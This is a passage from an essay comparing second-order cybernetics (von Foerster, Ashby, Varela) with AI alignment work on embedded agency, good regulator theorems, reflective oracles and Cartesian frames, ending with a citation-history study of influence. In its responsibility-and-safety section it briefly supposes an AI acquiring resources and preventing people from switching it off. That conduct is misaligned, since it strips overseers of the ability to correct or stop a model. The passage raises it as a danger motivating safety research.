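Control theorists later developed a stricter result called the internal model principle. In the version Thobani examines, different states of the environment must produce different states of the controller, and the controller must run without outside correction once regulation is perfect. These conditions exclude the fixed putter. Thobani argues that they are still too weak, because a bicycle's suspension spring meets them and so qualifies as a model of the ground under the front wheel. He would require a model to make predictions that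 the agent can use to guide its behaviour.

In a 2016 blog post, the mathematical physicist John Baez wrote that he got stuck on the 1970 paper because it uses basic notation in unusual ways and doesn't clearly state its hypotheses and conclusion. He gave his own guess at the core of the theorem instead.

The alignment researcher John Wentworth was harsher. In *Fixing The Good Regulator Theorem* (2021), he called the title and summary of Conant and Ashby's paper perhaps "the most misleading" he had ever seen in mathematics. He noticed that they first describe a regulator that receives information about disturbances, but their proof lets it respond directly to the system's state. A regulator that just copies the state and passes it on would then count as a model. Wentworth found that the proof also works if the regulator has to infer the state from its inputs, as long as they contain enough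 information. Even then, the proof shows only that the regulator behaves like one that first works out the state and then acts on it, though its internal process may be quite different.

A regulator can also achieve low entropy without doing anything useful. In a comment on *Fixing the Good Regulator Theorem*, one reader imagined a city whose streets tend to fill up with garbage. A regulator that tries to clean them succeeds only sometimes, while one that does nothing leaves them always full. The second produces lower entropy, so it counts as the "good" regulator. Another reader replied that Conant and Ashby had stated their criterion openly and never equated it with usefulness. That is true of the proof, but Conant and Ashby also presented the theorem as a basis for judging how well brains work, and their criterion would favor a brain that reliably kept its owner at a fatal temperature.

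The theorem may not cover an ordinary thermostat either, since a thermostat senses the room's temperature, which is the outcome, and not the weather that disturbs it. Conant and Ashby called this error-controlled regulation and considered it inferior because an error has to occur before the regulator can respond. They illustrated the difference with a cow in a stream of ice-cold air, whose skin senses the cold and whose brain temperature rises without first falling. They said that the theorem covers both kinds of regulation, but the proof does not include time, so it cannot represent a thermostat that repeatedly corrects its own errors. When a reader raised this objection to one of Harwood's posts, Harwood answered that the theorem is a toy model and that it interested him for agent foundations, not as a guide to building thermostats.

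Some authors still take the title literally. *From Maps to Metabolism* (2026), for instance, denies that the theorem has any bearing on consciousness but fully accepts that regulation requires an internal model.

### Memory and a choice of tasks

Wentworth wanted conditions under which a regulator has to store a model. He replaced low entropy with expected utility, the average value of the outcomes, and gave the regulator information in two stages. It first receives some data and can keep only a summary in memory. It later receives a task and has to act using the summary instead of the original data.

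Suppose a computer controls the heating in a greenhouse whose plants are worth $100, and frost would kill them unless the heating is on. In the evening its instruments give one of four readings. Reading A means a 10% chance of frost, B and C both mean 60%, and D means 80%. At midnight the computer receives the cost of heating for that night. Without heating, the expected loss is $10 for A, $60 for B or C, and $80 for D, so the computer should turn on the heating if it costs less than that.

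If heating always costs $30, the computer should heat after any reading except A, and it only has to remember whether to heat. One bit of memory is enough, and the computer never needs to distinguish 60% from 80%. But if heating may cost either $30 or $70, the computer should heat at $70 only after reading D, so it needs a different memory state for each of the three probabilities. It should use the same state for B and C, because telling them apart would take up memory without improving any decision.

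The content of the smallest sufficient memory is therefore exactly the probability of frost given the evening's data, whatever labels the computer uses for its memory states. Wentworth proved that this holds in general under four conditions:

- The regulator makes the best possible decisions.
- Information arrives in at least two stages, and the regulator has to carry some of it forward.
- It stores as little information as it can without making worse decisions.
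- The tasks are varied enough that, for any two different sets of probabilities about the system, some task has a different best response.

The proof has two halves. If two sets of data imply the same probabilities, the best responses to every task are the same, so a minimal memory treats the data alike. If they imply different probabilities, some task requires different responses, so the memory has to distinguish them. (Wentworth assumed for simplicity that there is only one best strategy.)

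This answers the objection about the golf putter, because a memory that never changed would fail on some tasks. But the third and fourth conditions are hard to meet. One reader compared the set-up to training a neural network, with the training data as the first stage, the weights as the memory and a new image to classify as the task. The weights usually hold more information than they need to, and training may never test everything that could matter. The theorem then supports only a weaker conclusion, that the weights must preserve any information from the training data that changes the best answers.

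Wentworth left open whether a regulator with imperfect information would behave the same way if it aimed for low entropy. The question is difficult because the regulator can't consider each input separately. Suppose it can make a room either 18° or 22° on any day. Both temperatures are equally good for keeping entropy low, provided it picks the same one every day, so the best action on a cold day depends on what it does on hot days. Wentworth thought this made the question resemble a problem in embedded agency.

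Harwood (2025), in *A Generalization of the Good Regulator Theorem*, showed how to overcome this difficulty. If a regulator randomizes between two actions after the same input, the distribution of outcomes is a mixture of the distributions each action would produce alone. The entropy of a mixture is at least the weighted average of the entropies of its parts. Always taking the action with the lower outcome entropy is therefore at least as good as randomizing, and strictly better if the distributions differ. By a similar argument, the simplest optimal regulator takes the same action after any two inputs that imply the same probabilities about the system. Harwood stressed that this result, like the original, concerns only how actions depend on inputs, not what happens inside the regulator.

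### Models recovered from behaviour

In *General agents contain world models*, Richens, Abel and colleagues at Google DeepMind (2025) also used a variety of tasks to show that agents need models, but they studied the agents' choices rather than the contents of their memory. They considered agents that can pursue many goals, each made up of a series of sub-goals. The researchers dismissed the 1970 theorem because the fact that an agent doesn't randomize isn't meaningful evidence that it has a model.

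Their method offers an agent choices between two incompatible goals. *What Capable Agents Must Know* (Nayebi, 2026) describes a set of such choices. Suppose a robot's push opens a certain door 70% of the time. The robot must choose whether its goal for the next 100 pushes is to open the door at most k times or more than k times. A competent robot chooses "more than k" when k is small and switches to "at most k" when k is around 70. An observer can infer the probability from the value of k at which the robot switches, even if the robot has no part that anyone would recognize as a model.

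Let P be the true probability that an action leads from one state to another, and let P̂ be the estimate that someone extracts from the agent's choices. Richens and colleagues proved that

|P̂ − P| ≤ √(2P(1 − P) / ((n − 1)(1 − δ))).

Here n is the largest number of sub-goals in a goal, and the agent's probability of achieving each goal is at least 1 − δ times that of the best possible agent. If P and δ are both 1/2, the error is at most 0.1 for an agent that meets this standard on goals with up to 101 sub-goals, and at most 0.01 for one that meets it on goals with up to 10,001.

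They also proved that nobody can extract such a model from an agent that optimizes only the immediate result of its next action. Nayebi sees this as the problem with the 1970 theorem, since a constant action can be enough for immediate control. He extended the approach to agents that randomize, perform well only on average, or see only part of their environment.

The agents in these results are dualistic, like AIXI, so the extracted model describes what the door does when the robot pushes it, but not how the robot decides to push.

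### Beliefs that an observer attributes

In *A "Good Regulator Theorem" for Embodied Agents*, Virgo, Biehl and colleagues (2025) kept the broad claim that every good regulator has a model, but changed what having a model means. In their theorem, whenever an agent performs a regulation task, an observer can interpret the agent as having beliefs about its environment and updating them as it receives new information.

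They describe an agent with states x in an environment with states y. At each step, the agent's state determines its action, the action and y determine the next y and a sensor reading, and the reading and x determine the next x. An observer chooses a set G of pairs (x, y) that count as good. The agent is a good regulator if there is a set of pairs, here called K, that meets three conditions:

- K is not empty.
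- Every pair in K is also in G.
- If the current pair is in K, the next pair is in K too.

If the agent and environment start in K, they therefore stay within G forever. The observer can then define the agent's beliefs in state x as

ψ(x) = {y : (x, y) is in K}.

This is the set of environment states that the agent, according to the observer, considers possible. No probabilities are involved.

A thermostat makes a good example. Suppose a room warms by one degree a minute when the heater is on and cools by one degree a minute when it is off. The sensor reads "cold" at 19° or below, "fine" at 20° and "warm" at 21° or above. The thermostat switches the heater on after "cold", switches it off after "warm", and otherwise leaves it alone. Its state x is either on or off. If G contains all pairs with a temperature between 19° and 21°, the only possible K is the cycle

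(on, 19°) → (on, 20°) → (off, 21°) → (off, 20°) → (on, 19°).

ψ(on) is {19°, 20°} and ψ(off) is {20°, 21°}. The observer says that when the heater is on, the thermostat believes the room is at 19° or 20°.

Virgo and colleagues count these sets as beliefs only if the agent never rules out a possibility that its earlier beliefs and the new reading leave open. When the heater is on, someone who knew only that the room was at 19° or 20° would expect 20° or 21° next, and would conclude from a "warm" reading that it was at 21°. The thermostat switches to off, where its beliefs are {20°, 21°}. This set is less precise, but it is allowed because it includes 21° and an agent may forget information.

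They proved that a set K meets the three conditions exactly when the beliefs ψ defined from it meet three matching ones: the beliefs update consistently, are non-empty in at least one state, and always imply that the current situation is good. The proof is short because ψ is another way of writing K. The result covers agents that regulate themselves as well as their surroundings, since G can specify a range for an animal's body temperature, but the beliefs are still about the environment.

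The observer's choices affect which beliefs they attribute to the thermostat. A second observer might accept any temperature between 18° and 22° and choose the largest possible K, which contains 18° to 21° with the heater on and 19° to 22° with the heater off. The second observer therefore attributes vaguer beliefs to the same thermostat. Virgo and colleagues list three decisions the observer makes: which part of the world to treat as the agent, what to regard as its goal, and how to interpret it as achieving that goal.

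But an observer can't attribute successful regulation to just anything. If an electrician reverses the thermostat's wires, so that "warm" turns the heater on and "cold" turns it off, the room always leaves the range from 19° to 21°. Although the observer chooses which goal to ask about, the wiring and the room determine whether a K exists for it, and in this case none does. Virgo and colleagues likewise hold that the patterns that make an interpretation possible are real properties of the system.

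Virgo and colleagues' theorem applies to every good regulator partly because trivial models count. A doorstop that holds a door open has only one state, so its beliefs are always the same set K, while the beliefs of a detective eliminating suspects change with each clue. Virgo and colleagues don't yet have a measure that distinguishes the two cases. Unlike Conant and Ashby, they don't conclude that a designer should start by building a model.

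### The observer in the original theorem

Conant and Ashby defined S as the state of "the rest of the system", which excludes the regulator. Their result depends on this exclusion. If S included the regulator's action, the action would be a function of S for every possible regulator, even one that tossed a coin, because anyone who knew S would already know the action. The theorem would then no longer distinguish good regulators from bad ones. It therefore can't be applied directly to an embedded agent that has to model itself.

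The theorem also has no term for the observer who defines the variables, and neither does von Foerster's 1959 formula for order. Yet the observer's choices affect the result. If the observer records the room's temperature only as above or below 22°, a computer that cools the room every day always produces the same outcome, "below", so ignoring the weather is optimal. With a more precise thermometer, the same computer produces 15° on cold days and 20° on the rest, and is no longer optimal.

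Ashby gave the Biological Computer Laboratory as his address on the paper, and Maturana's report on observers came out of the same laboratory that year. But the theorem belongs to first-order cybernetics, since it describes a regulator and a separate system from outside both. An alignment researcher can adopt or repair it without accepting that a theory must include the observer who states it. Wentworth's version also keeps the regulator and the system separate. In the comments on his post, one researcher, apparently Demski, hoped for a future theorem about embedded rather than dualistic agents.

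Virgo and colleagues come closer to second-order cybernetics, because G and K represent an observer's choices mathematically. However, the pairs (x, y) do not include the observer's own states, and the theorem does not describe how the observer makes those choices or how they affect the thermostat.

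## Where the two bodies of work agree and where they differ

Second-order cybernetics and agent foundations share some mathematics, so their similarity can be tested case by case. Some matches are much closer than others.

### Three answers to the liar

Both traditions have an answer to the equation x = not-x. Varela gave x a third truth value, □. Spencer-Brown let x alternate between true and false over time. A reflective oracle answers at random, so a program that contradicts it outputs 1 half the time. For a single statement, these answers look alike, since □ behaves like 1/2 and an alternating value is true half the time.

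The answers come apart when someone combines statements. Let p and q be two values of the same kind, with 1 for true and 0 for false:

| | Varela's third value | Alternation | Fair coin |
|---|---|---|---|
| **p** | □ | 0, 1, 0, 1, … | 1 half the time |
| **not p** | □ | 1, 0, 1, 0, … | 1 half the time |
| **p or not p** | □ | always 1 | always 1 |
| **p or q** | □ | 0, 1, 0, 1, … if in step, always 1 if out of step | 1 three-quarters of the time if independent |

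Varela changed the logic by putting □ in place of truth and falsehood, whereas the alignment theorists kept ordinary logic and solved for the probability that something is true. On any single run, the program outputs either 0 or 1. Similarly, a logical inductor's price for its version of the liar approaches 50 cents, but on each day the sentence is either true or false.

This matters to an agent that has to act. Suppose two players each show heads or tails. The second player pays the first $2 if both show heads, $1 if both show tails, and nothing otherwise. In equilibrium each shows heads with probability 1/3, because the first player then expects the same amount from heads (2 × 1/3) as from tails (1 × 2/3). Players who use a reflective oracle can reach this probability. Varela's logic has only one value between true and false, so it would represent 1/3 and 1/2 by the same value. Alternating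 between heads and tails is worse still, because an opponent who notices the pattern can predict the next coin.

### Reaching a fixed point and proving that one exists

For von Foerster, a creature reaches a fixed point by repeating a movement. Fallenstein and colleagues used Kakutani's theorem to prove that reflective oracles exist, but the theorem gives no procedure for finding one, and no program can compute one.

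Neither method could replace the other. A proof that a steady grip exists would not explain how the infant squeezing a ball reaches it. Repetition fails on the program that contradicts the oracle, because correcting the oracle's answer always makes the opposite answer right.

When there are several fixed points, however, repetition can settle where two agents end up, which an existence proof leaves open. Suppose the two robots on the narrow road start on different sides, and each copies the side that the other chose last time. If they both copy at once, they swap sides and collide at every meeting, just as repeatedly applying von Foerster's function e^(cos x) can alternate between two values. If they take turns copying, they agree after one change and stay in agreement. The theory of reflective oracles assumes such agreement, so von Foerster's interest in how a stable state comes about is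 a useful corrective, although he had no general theorem about when it happens.

### Choosing the boundary

The two bodies of work agree more closely on boundaries. Von Foerster said in 1959 that an investigator has to decide where a system ends, and that moving this boundary can change whether the system counts as self-organizing. Garrabrant's Cartesian frames apply a similar idea to agents, since what an agent can observe or control depends on the frame. The post *Boundaries vs Frames* gives a reason that also fits von Foerster's view: "we are simply not given a pre-factored world."

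Frames add a way to compare one division with another. Garrabrant, Herrmann and Lopez-Wild (2021), in *Cartesian Frames*, describe a driver who can take a seaside road or a highway. She values the seaside road at 1 in rain, 5 under cloud and 7 in sun, and the highway at 5 in any weather. Then she discovers a country road worth 6 in any weather. A map from the old frame to the new one sends each old option to a new option, and each kind of weather in the new frame back to one in the old frame, so that the outcomes agree:

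a · h(f) = g(a) ⋆ f.

Here a is an old option, g(a) is the matching new one, f is the weather in the new frame, and h(f) is the matching weather in the old one. · and ⋆ stand for the outcomes in the old and new frames. In this example each road and kind of weather corresponds to itself. No map goes the other way, because neither old road is worth 6 in any weather. This one-way relation represents the driver's gain of an option. Garrabrant and colleagues treat promises in the same way. Someone who has committed to the highway is a smaller agent within her earlier self, much as a sales department is an agent within a company. Von Foerster could add up entropy on the two sides of a boundary, but he had no comparable way to relate the system inside one boundary to the system inside another.

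Drawing the boundary differently can also change what an agent should do. Demski and Garrabrant consider an agent that plays the Prisoner's Dilemma against an exact copy of itself. If the agent draws the boundary around itself alone, defecting seems better. If it draws the boundary around both copies, they can only both cooperate or both defect, and cooperating is better. In von Foerster's bucket of sand example, moving the boundary changes only a measurement.

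Within any one frame, though, the agent is again separate from its environment and free to choose among its options. Someone outside the frame has to pick it, just as von Foerster's investigator picks the boundary.

Engineers build some boundaries rather than just drawing them. *The Cartesian Cut in Agentic AI* (2026) describes agents in which separate software connects a language model, first trained to predict text, to tools and controls. This separation makes it easier to add tools and govern the system, but it creates a bottleneck between the model and the software. Embedded agency treats a clean boundary as a false assumption about the world, but here engineers have reasons to build one. Moving that boundary means rebuilding the system, which affects its autonomy, its robustness and people's ability to oversee it.

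### Order, language and the cost of looking

Solomonoff published the work on description length that alignment theorists rely on two decades before von Foerster's lecture on order. The two men used description length differently. Von Foerster's method can measure how orderly the first nine of his digits are (8, 5, 4, 9, 1, 7, 6, 3, 2), but it doesn't predict the next digit. Solomonoff's prior makes predictions by giving shorter programs more weight. If a program that lists the digits alphabetically by their English names is ten bits shorter than a program that continues in some other way, it gets 1,024 times the weight, and it predicts that the next digit is 0.

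Von Foerster concluded that people invent order, whereas in Solomonoff's theory a change of language has only a limited effect on the total prediction error. Demski and Garrabrant point out that AIXI's prediction error has a similar limit, relative to any computable predictor, even if the world is not computable.

Von Foerster's moral fits agents better than it fits observers. If AIXI's language gives a false hypothesis too short a description, AIXI may press the left button forever, so its language partly determines what it will ever see. But AIXI did not invent the fact that the right button would give it more reward.

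Von Foerster came closer to embedded agency at another point in the same lecture. He described the demon that the physicist James Clerk Maxwell imagined, which sorts fast molecules from slow ones and so seems to create order without using energy. Von Foerster explained that the demon needs a flashlight to see the molecules, and the battery runs down, so the second law of thermodynamics still holds. This demon is a physical observer that drains the battery by observing, much as the agent in Soares's example overheats the box of prizes by calculating. But von Foerster called the point "quite irrelevant to my story" because he wanted to show that the demon's sorting is equivalent to the work of a Turing machine.

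### The theorist and the agent

The two traditions differ most in their aims. Soares took the agent's heat into account because he wanted to know how such an agent should reason, while von Foerster wanted a theory that covers the person writing it.

Ross Ashby expressed a similar idea to von Foerster's in a 1955 journal entry, which Mick Ashby (2022) quotes in *Problems with Abstract Observers and Advantages of a Model-Centric Cybernetics Paradigm*. Ross Ashby wrote that because he had to think with a mammalian brain, he was likely to find in the world only what that brain let him find.

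Demski and Garrabrant, by contrast, want a theory of Emmy, their example of an embedded agent, and they admit that they look at her from outside. In the five-and-ten problem, they describe the situation and then place an agent in it. If that agent does badly, they can consider another. They observe that anyone who can do this has already divided the world into an agent and everything else, "which is most of the work."

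"Embedded Agency" criticizes Orseau and Ring for defining intelligence in terms of a very intelligent designer who thinks about reality from outside. It objects that an embedded agent can't step out of the universe to work out how to think. This objection may also apply to the paper itself.

Writing a theory from outside is not itself a problem, because the theory may still be true of the person who wrote it. A doctor who studies other people's kidneys, for example, may produce a theory that is true of her own. The problem with Orseau and Ring's equation is that it selects the best program without explaining how that program should reason. Demski and Garrabrant say that the answers they seek need not run on any computer, but they do want an account of rational belief for an agent that, like Emmy, is part of the world it reasons about.

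By that standard, the results in embedded agency vary. Logical induction does well because its definition specifies what a reasoner's probabilities should be like, and a computer can in principle calculate them. Reflective oracles do less well because the theory describes how agents reason once they have an oracle, but somebody has to give them all the same one. Cartesian frames leave the central question to the theorist, who must supply the outcomes of options the agent never takes, so the objection to Orseau and Ring does apply to them.

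Von Foerster's demand was stricter, because he wanted a theory to explain how someone came to write it. A successful theory of embedded agents would not have to do this. It would cover the people who wrote it, but only as examples of embedded agents. Demski and Garrabrant do look to people for clues, and remark that people have no trouble taking the ten dollars. Von Foerster did not provide the explanation he demanded. The closest thing in his 1972 lecture is a formula for the word "I", applied to itself without end, which he put into words as "the observed relation between myself and observing myself."

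Whether a theory has to include the theorist depends on its subject. A theory of a thermostat can leave out the engineer, but a theory of a robot that has learned to anticipate its programmer's interventions has to include the programmer. Orseau and Ring counted programmers as part of the environment, but left open which part of the whole computation is the agent and where its boundary with the environment lies.

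The two traditions also start from different points of view. An agent that uses bridging hypotheses describes a world as if from outside, then looks for itself in it. Demski and Garrabrant compare this to the philosopher Thomas Nagel's "view from nowhere" and suspect it is a strange way for an agent to think. *Introduction to Cartesian Frames* also begins with a set of possible worlds in the third person, then adds a first-person perspective with choices and uncertainty. Von Foerster instead began with one creature's movements and sensations and tried to get from there to a world it shares with others.

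### Does an observer need a purpose?

Mick Ashby thinks the observer was a poor choice of central character. He argues that a pure observer has no purpose except observing, like someone who meditates so deeply with open eyes that they neither react to nor remember what they see. Once an observer has a purpose, a better word is available, such as "modeler" for someone who observes a system to model it, or "auditor" for someone who observes it to check that it breaks no laws. The "cybernetics of observing systems" could therefore mean the cybernetics of any activity that involves observation. He also finds it arbitrary to divide cybernetics by whether a system contains an observer.

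This criticism is a little unfair to von Foerster, who said in "Cybernetics of Cybernetics" that observers must be free to stipulate their own purpose, because otherwise somebody else will do it for them. But it is a good criticism of his equations, since COORD turns one observation into the next and nothing in it represents what the creature wants. Without a purpose, we also can't say how detailed a model should be. As Mick Ashby points out, a neurologist needs a far more detailed model of a pig's brain than a butcher does. Wentworth's theorem is an exact version of this point, since the smallest memory a regulator needs depends on the variety of tasks it may face.

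Alignment theorists mostly avoid the problem by giving their agents rewards or preferences from the start. A logical inductor has no goal, but it has to meet a definite standard, which is that the traders cannot exploit its prices.

Mick Ashby proposes replacing the pure observer with a regulator that has a purpose, a model, a part that decides, and a channel through which it acts. Its observer only feeds data to the model, as a keyboard feeds data to a computer. A second-order regulator also has a model of itself. His main example is the committee that sets interest rates at the US Federal Reserve. The committee generally meets every six weeks, and if its next meeting were six months away, it would have to account for that in today's decision.

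Such a regulator resembles an embedded agent more than von Foerster's observer does. But Mick Ashby prefers to keep its self-model separate from its model of the outside system, although he grants that one model could hold both. Separate models work for the committee, which controls the date of its own next meeting. They work less well for a robot under a falling anvil, because the robot must represent that an object in its world model can destroy the computer in its self-model. His argument also relies on Conant and Ashby's theorem to show that a regulator must have a model, but their proof does not establish this.

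### Stability and success

The five-and-ten problem shows how the two traditions judge success differently. An agent choosing between five and ten dollars takes the five because it believes taking the ten would leave it worse off, and its choice bears out the belief. Demski and Garrabrant stress that further learning or thought won't correct the mistake. The belief and the action form a fixed point, and von Foerster's equation gives no reason to prefer a better one. An alignment theorist would say the agent has failed, because it could have had ten dollars.

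Von Foerster also did not think accurate predictions settle which theory to adopt. He argued that Copernicus put the sun at the centre of the planetary system when earth-centred astronomy was predicting better than ever. He thought some scientists of his own time were likewise turning from objects to observers because the old approach, though still flawless, had become sterile.

Von Foerster understood that living things must predict. In the preface to his collected essays, he wrote that a creature needs memory to know what to expect, so that it doesn't fall off a cliff or get eaten by a tiger. His 1976 equations leave out this need for prediction, so the condition obs = COORD(obs) doesn't distinguish a creature that avoided the fall from one that fell and no longer moves.

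### Part of the universe

In his Paris talk on ethics, von Foerster asked whether he was apart from the universe, looking at it "as if through a peephole," or part of it, so that whenever he acted he changed both himself and the universe. Demski and Garrabrant draw a very similar contrast between Alexei, who sees his game through a screen, and Emmy, whom they describe as "the universe poking itself."

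However, von Foerster thought that no evidence or logic could decide whether a person is part of the universe or apart from it, so each person is free to choose an answer and responsible for the choice. Emmy has no such freedom, because a falling anvil will break a robot's computer even if the robot decides that it is apart from the universe. Von Foerster could reply that he was asking how people should regard themselves and each other, not whether they have bodies. That question is reasonable, but alignment theorists ask a different one.

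Von Foerster also held that the environment contains no information and that a creature can compute a reality without an external environment. Demski and Garrabrant consider a similar idea, that perhaps there is no right answer about what would happen if an agent acted differently, and the agent just invents one. They reply that this "doesn't dissolve the mystery", because real agents do something when they make decisions, and nobody can yet say what it is. Pribram's question about surprises in his laboratory was a similar challenge, because even if people invent the framework, something still has to explain why some inventions work better than others.

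### Responsibility and safety

Von Foerster wanted people to take responsibility for what they say and do. He disliked the scientific habit of changing "I observed" to "it can be observed", since "it" can't be responsible for anything. He also disliked hierarchies in which everyone can say they were told to act as they did. His ethical rule was to always act so as to increase the total number of choices.

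Following this rule requires knowing when two choices count as different. In Cartesian frames, Garrabrant and colleagues count two options as one if they lead to the same outcome in every state of the environment. The rule also doesn't specify whose choices matter most. An AI system that applied it mainly to its own choices would have reason to acquire resources and to stop people from switching it off.

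That kind of danger is a main reason researchers have recommended work on embedded agency. Demski and Garrabrant think that the picture of an agent outside its environment becomes less realistic as AI systems become smarter. That picture was still standard in 2025, when Meulemans and colleagues noted that the usual theory of learning from rewards treats agents as decoupled from their environment. But Demski and Garrabrant compare their work to science more than to engineering, and they don't claim that each of their puzzles corresponds to some future accident. They present embedded agency as a central mystery about how the universe works, which puts their motives not so far from von Foerster's.

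Some recent cyberneticians also aim to build safe machines. *Exploring the Human-AI Nexus* (2023) applies the ethics of second-order cybernetics to AI and warns that it could become too late to give the technology ethical foundations. Mick Ashby proposes a third regulator that has a model of ethically acceptable situations and stops the other two regulators from violating it. Someone would have to write that model, and it would be an imperfect proxy for what is ethical, just as height is an imperfect proxy for basketball ability.

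### How deep the likeness goes

A sceptic can say that the two traditions share little more than a vocabulary. Fixed points and self-reference appear wherever something depends on itself, as when an election forecast affects the vote it predicts. The proofs about reflective oracles and logical inductors rely on theorems from topology and logic, and none relies on a result by von Foerster or Varela. Even when both traditions use x = not-x, they use it for different purposes. Von Foerster was trying to explain how a creature comes to perceive a ball, while Demski and Garrabrant want to know how an agent can reliably pick the larger of two bills.

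Much of the mathematics of self-reference has a common source, but that source is too general to show any special kinship between the two bodies of work. *Fixed Points and Diagonal Arguments* (Milewski 2019) traces Gödel's incompleteness theorem, Russell's paradox, Turing's halting problem and Cantor's argument to a theorem by the American mathematician William Lawvere. The theorem's proof is a more general form of Kauffman's argument for reflexive domains. If every possible rule that gives a value to each member of a collection is represented by a member, then any function from values to values has a fixed point. But if the only values are true and false, "not" has no fixed point, so no collection can represent every such rule. The same proof can therefore establish either that a fixed point exists or that something is impossible. Lawvere's theorem also covers Cantor's work on infinite sets,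 which has nothing to do with observers, and it does not by itself prove that reflective oracles exist.

More specifically, both bodies of work consider subjects who have to take account of each other. Von Foerster relied on such subjects to make objects objective, but he gave no conditions under which this would succeed. Leike and colleagues studied agents whose hypotheses include one another, and proved that with the right kind of exploration they come close to an equilibrium. This result gives a precise answer to a question very like one that von Foerster left vague. However, equilibrium is not the same as agreement about an object such as a ball, since two players can be in equilibrium while trying to deceive each other.

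Both also needed the observers or agents to share something beforehand, a real world for von Foerster and an oracle for Leike and colleagues.

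## What the record shows about influence

Alignment researchers could have learned ideas from second-order cybernetics or arrived at similar ones independently. If they learned them from cybernetics, the easiest evidence to find would be citations in the papers that defined alignment research.

### The reference lists

Demski and Garrabrant describe their survey as largely a "refactoring" of the problems in an earlier research agenda by Soares and Benya Fallenstein. MIRI's *Our new technical research agenda overview* (2014) introduced that agenda along with six supporting papers, including Soares's report on realistic world-models. Ideas from cybernetics could have reached the survey through the agenda or the report, so their reference lists matter as much as the survey's own.

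None of the three lists contains anything by von Foerster, Maturana, Varela, Ashby or Wiener. Neither does the list in the 2026 paper by Baltieri and colleagues, which builds on the survey. The table compares all four lists, beginning with the one in *MIRI Technical Research Agenda*.

| | Works cited | Oldest work | Closest to cybernetics |
|---|---|---|---|
| *MIRI Technical Research Agenda* | 56 | Edgar Allan Poe on a chess-playing machine, 1836 | Shannon on chess, Rapoport on the Prisoner's Dilemma, Good on "ultraintelligent" machines |
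| Soares | 16 | Solomonoff on induction, 1960 | none |
| Demski and Garrabrant | 63 | Löb's theorem, 1955 | none |
| Baltieri and colleagues | 65 | an experiment on movement and vision, 1963 | a paper on "essential variables", which is Ashby's term |

Soares and Fallenstein cite a wide range of sources in the agenda, including Poe, Gödel's 1934 lectures and two military standards for computer systems. Soares's own report draws on a much narrower literature. Half of its 16 references are works by Solomonoff or works that Hutter wrote or co-wrote.

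Only five of Demski and Garrabrant's references date from before 1990: Löb's paper, two works on decision theory, Charles Goodhart's paper on monetary policy, and Nagel's *The View from Nowhere*. More than a third of all their references are blog and forum posts. They were clearly willing to cite informal sources, so they could easily have credited a post about von Foerster if one had given them an idea.

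They also explain that their list of problems overlaps with the agenda's because both lists came from asking which aspects of real-world optimization seemed most confusing. This is some evidence that they did not take the problems from cybernetics, but they were explaining how they chose the problems, not what they had read.

### People on the edge of cybernetics

Whether the agenda cites any cyberneticians depends on who counts as one. Shannon spoke at the Macy meetings. Anatol Rapoport helped found the Society for General Systems Research, whose members shared many interests with the cyberneticians. I. J. Good, a British statistician, belonged to the Ratio Club, a London dining club for people interested in cybernetics, as did Ashby, MacKay and Turing.

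Some authors whom MIRI's researchers cited therefore had personal links to early cybernetics. But of the three works in the agenda's list, one is about chess, one about a two-player game, and one about machines that could design better machines. All three appeared before von Foerster distinguished observed systems from observing systems.

A citation of von Neumann can similarly be mistaken for a link to cybernetics, because he described the self-reproducing machine that Löfgren later tried to improve on. Soares and Fallenstein cite him and Morgenstern in a paper on decision theory, but only for the assumption that a utility function can describe an agent's preferences. That assumption comes from game theory and has nothing to do with self-reproduction.

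The agenda also cites the 1955 proposal by John McCarthy and his colleagues for a summer workshop at Dartmouth College. The proposal introduced the term "artificial intelligence", which McCarthy later wrote that he had chosen partly to escape association with cybernetics. Someone who entered alignment through computer science could therefore have studied AI thoroughly without coming across von Foerster.

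### An influence that left a trail

Orseau and Ring's influence on MIRI's researchers is much easier to document. They presented *Space-Time Embedded Intelligence* at a conference in Oxford in December 2012, and the proceedings also include a paper by Demski. In 2014 Fallenstein and Soares published "Problems of Self-Reference in Self-Improving Space-Time Embedded Intelligence", whose title repeats Orseau and Ring's phrase. Orseau was an editor of the volume in which it appeared.

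In 2015 Soares explained in a footnote why their equation did not solve his problem, and Demski and Garrabrant also criticized it later. The record therefore includes a borrowed phrase, occasions when the people could have met, and a published disagreement. The disagreement is the best evidence that Soares had read the earlier paper closely. The three MIRI reference lists contain no comparable starting point for tracing an influence from von Foerster.

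### Contacts since 2021

Alignment researchers did encounter cybernetics later. The contacts described here all came after Demski and Garrabrant published their survey, so they cannot have shaped it.

Wentworth's post on Conant and Ashby, *Fixing The Good Regulator Theorem*, dates from early 2021. More than 40 later posts and comments link to it, the most recent from December 2025. One is titled "Requisite Variety", after Ashby's law that a regulator's responses need at least as much variety as the disturbances it has to counter. Alignment researchers have therefore discussed Ashby's ideas for years, but these ideas come from first-order cybernetics.

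The second contact came through neuroscience. In *Understanding Agency with Jan Kulveit* (May 2024), Filan interviewed Kulveit, the head of an alignment group at Charles University in Prague. Much of their conversation was about active inference, a theory developed by Karl Friston and others. It holds that the brain constantly predicts its sensory input and can correct an error either by changing the prediction or by acting on the world. For example, someone who predicts holding a cup of tea can make the prediction true by picking up the cup. Kulveit mentioned cybernetics only once, when he described the older control systems that keep an animal's body stable, which is again first-order cybernetics.

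One of Kulveit's examples is closer to von Foerster. He imagined being somewhere in a large building and seeing only the pictures from hundreds of security cameras. Someone there could learn the building's layout without knowing which person on the screens they were. The quickest way to find out would be to wave and see who waves. Filan suggested looking for the desk with all the monitors instead. Kulveit granted that it could be done without acting, but thought this would be slower and less reliable. He used the example to argue that language models will understand their own place in the world better as they learn more from the effects of their actions.

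Von Foerster's 1976 equations describe the same loop between movement and sensation. He used it to explain stable objects, whereas Kulveit was looking for the observer in the picture. Kulveit did not mention von Foerster, Maturana or Varela in the interview.

Kulveit also said that people in alignment who described language models as simulators were "basically reinventing stuff" from active inference. If he is right, alignment researchers have rediscovered a neighbouring field's ideas at least once, which makes it more plausible that they did the same with cybernetics. But he inferred this from the similarity of the ideas, so his example has the same weakness as the comparison with von Foerster.

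His group also has close ties to Principles of Intelligent Behavior in Biological and Social Systems, a fellowship programme that brings ideas from biology and the social sciences into alignment. Nora Ammann, one of the programme's founders, has worked for both. The work of Maturana and Varela could plausibly have reached alignment through the programme, although the programme's existence doesn't show that it did.

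A third point of contact is *The Viable System Model & Multi-Scale Agency*, a 2026 post about the English management theorist Stafford Beer. The post aims at a theory of agents composed of smaller agents, and borrows Beer's division of an organization into five levels, from daily operations up to its identity and values. To explain requisite variety, it retells Beer's story of an alien trying to stop a football team from scoring. Rocks on the pitch won't work, because the players dribble around them, but another football team might.

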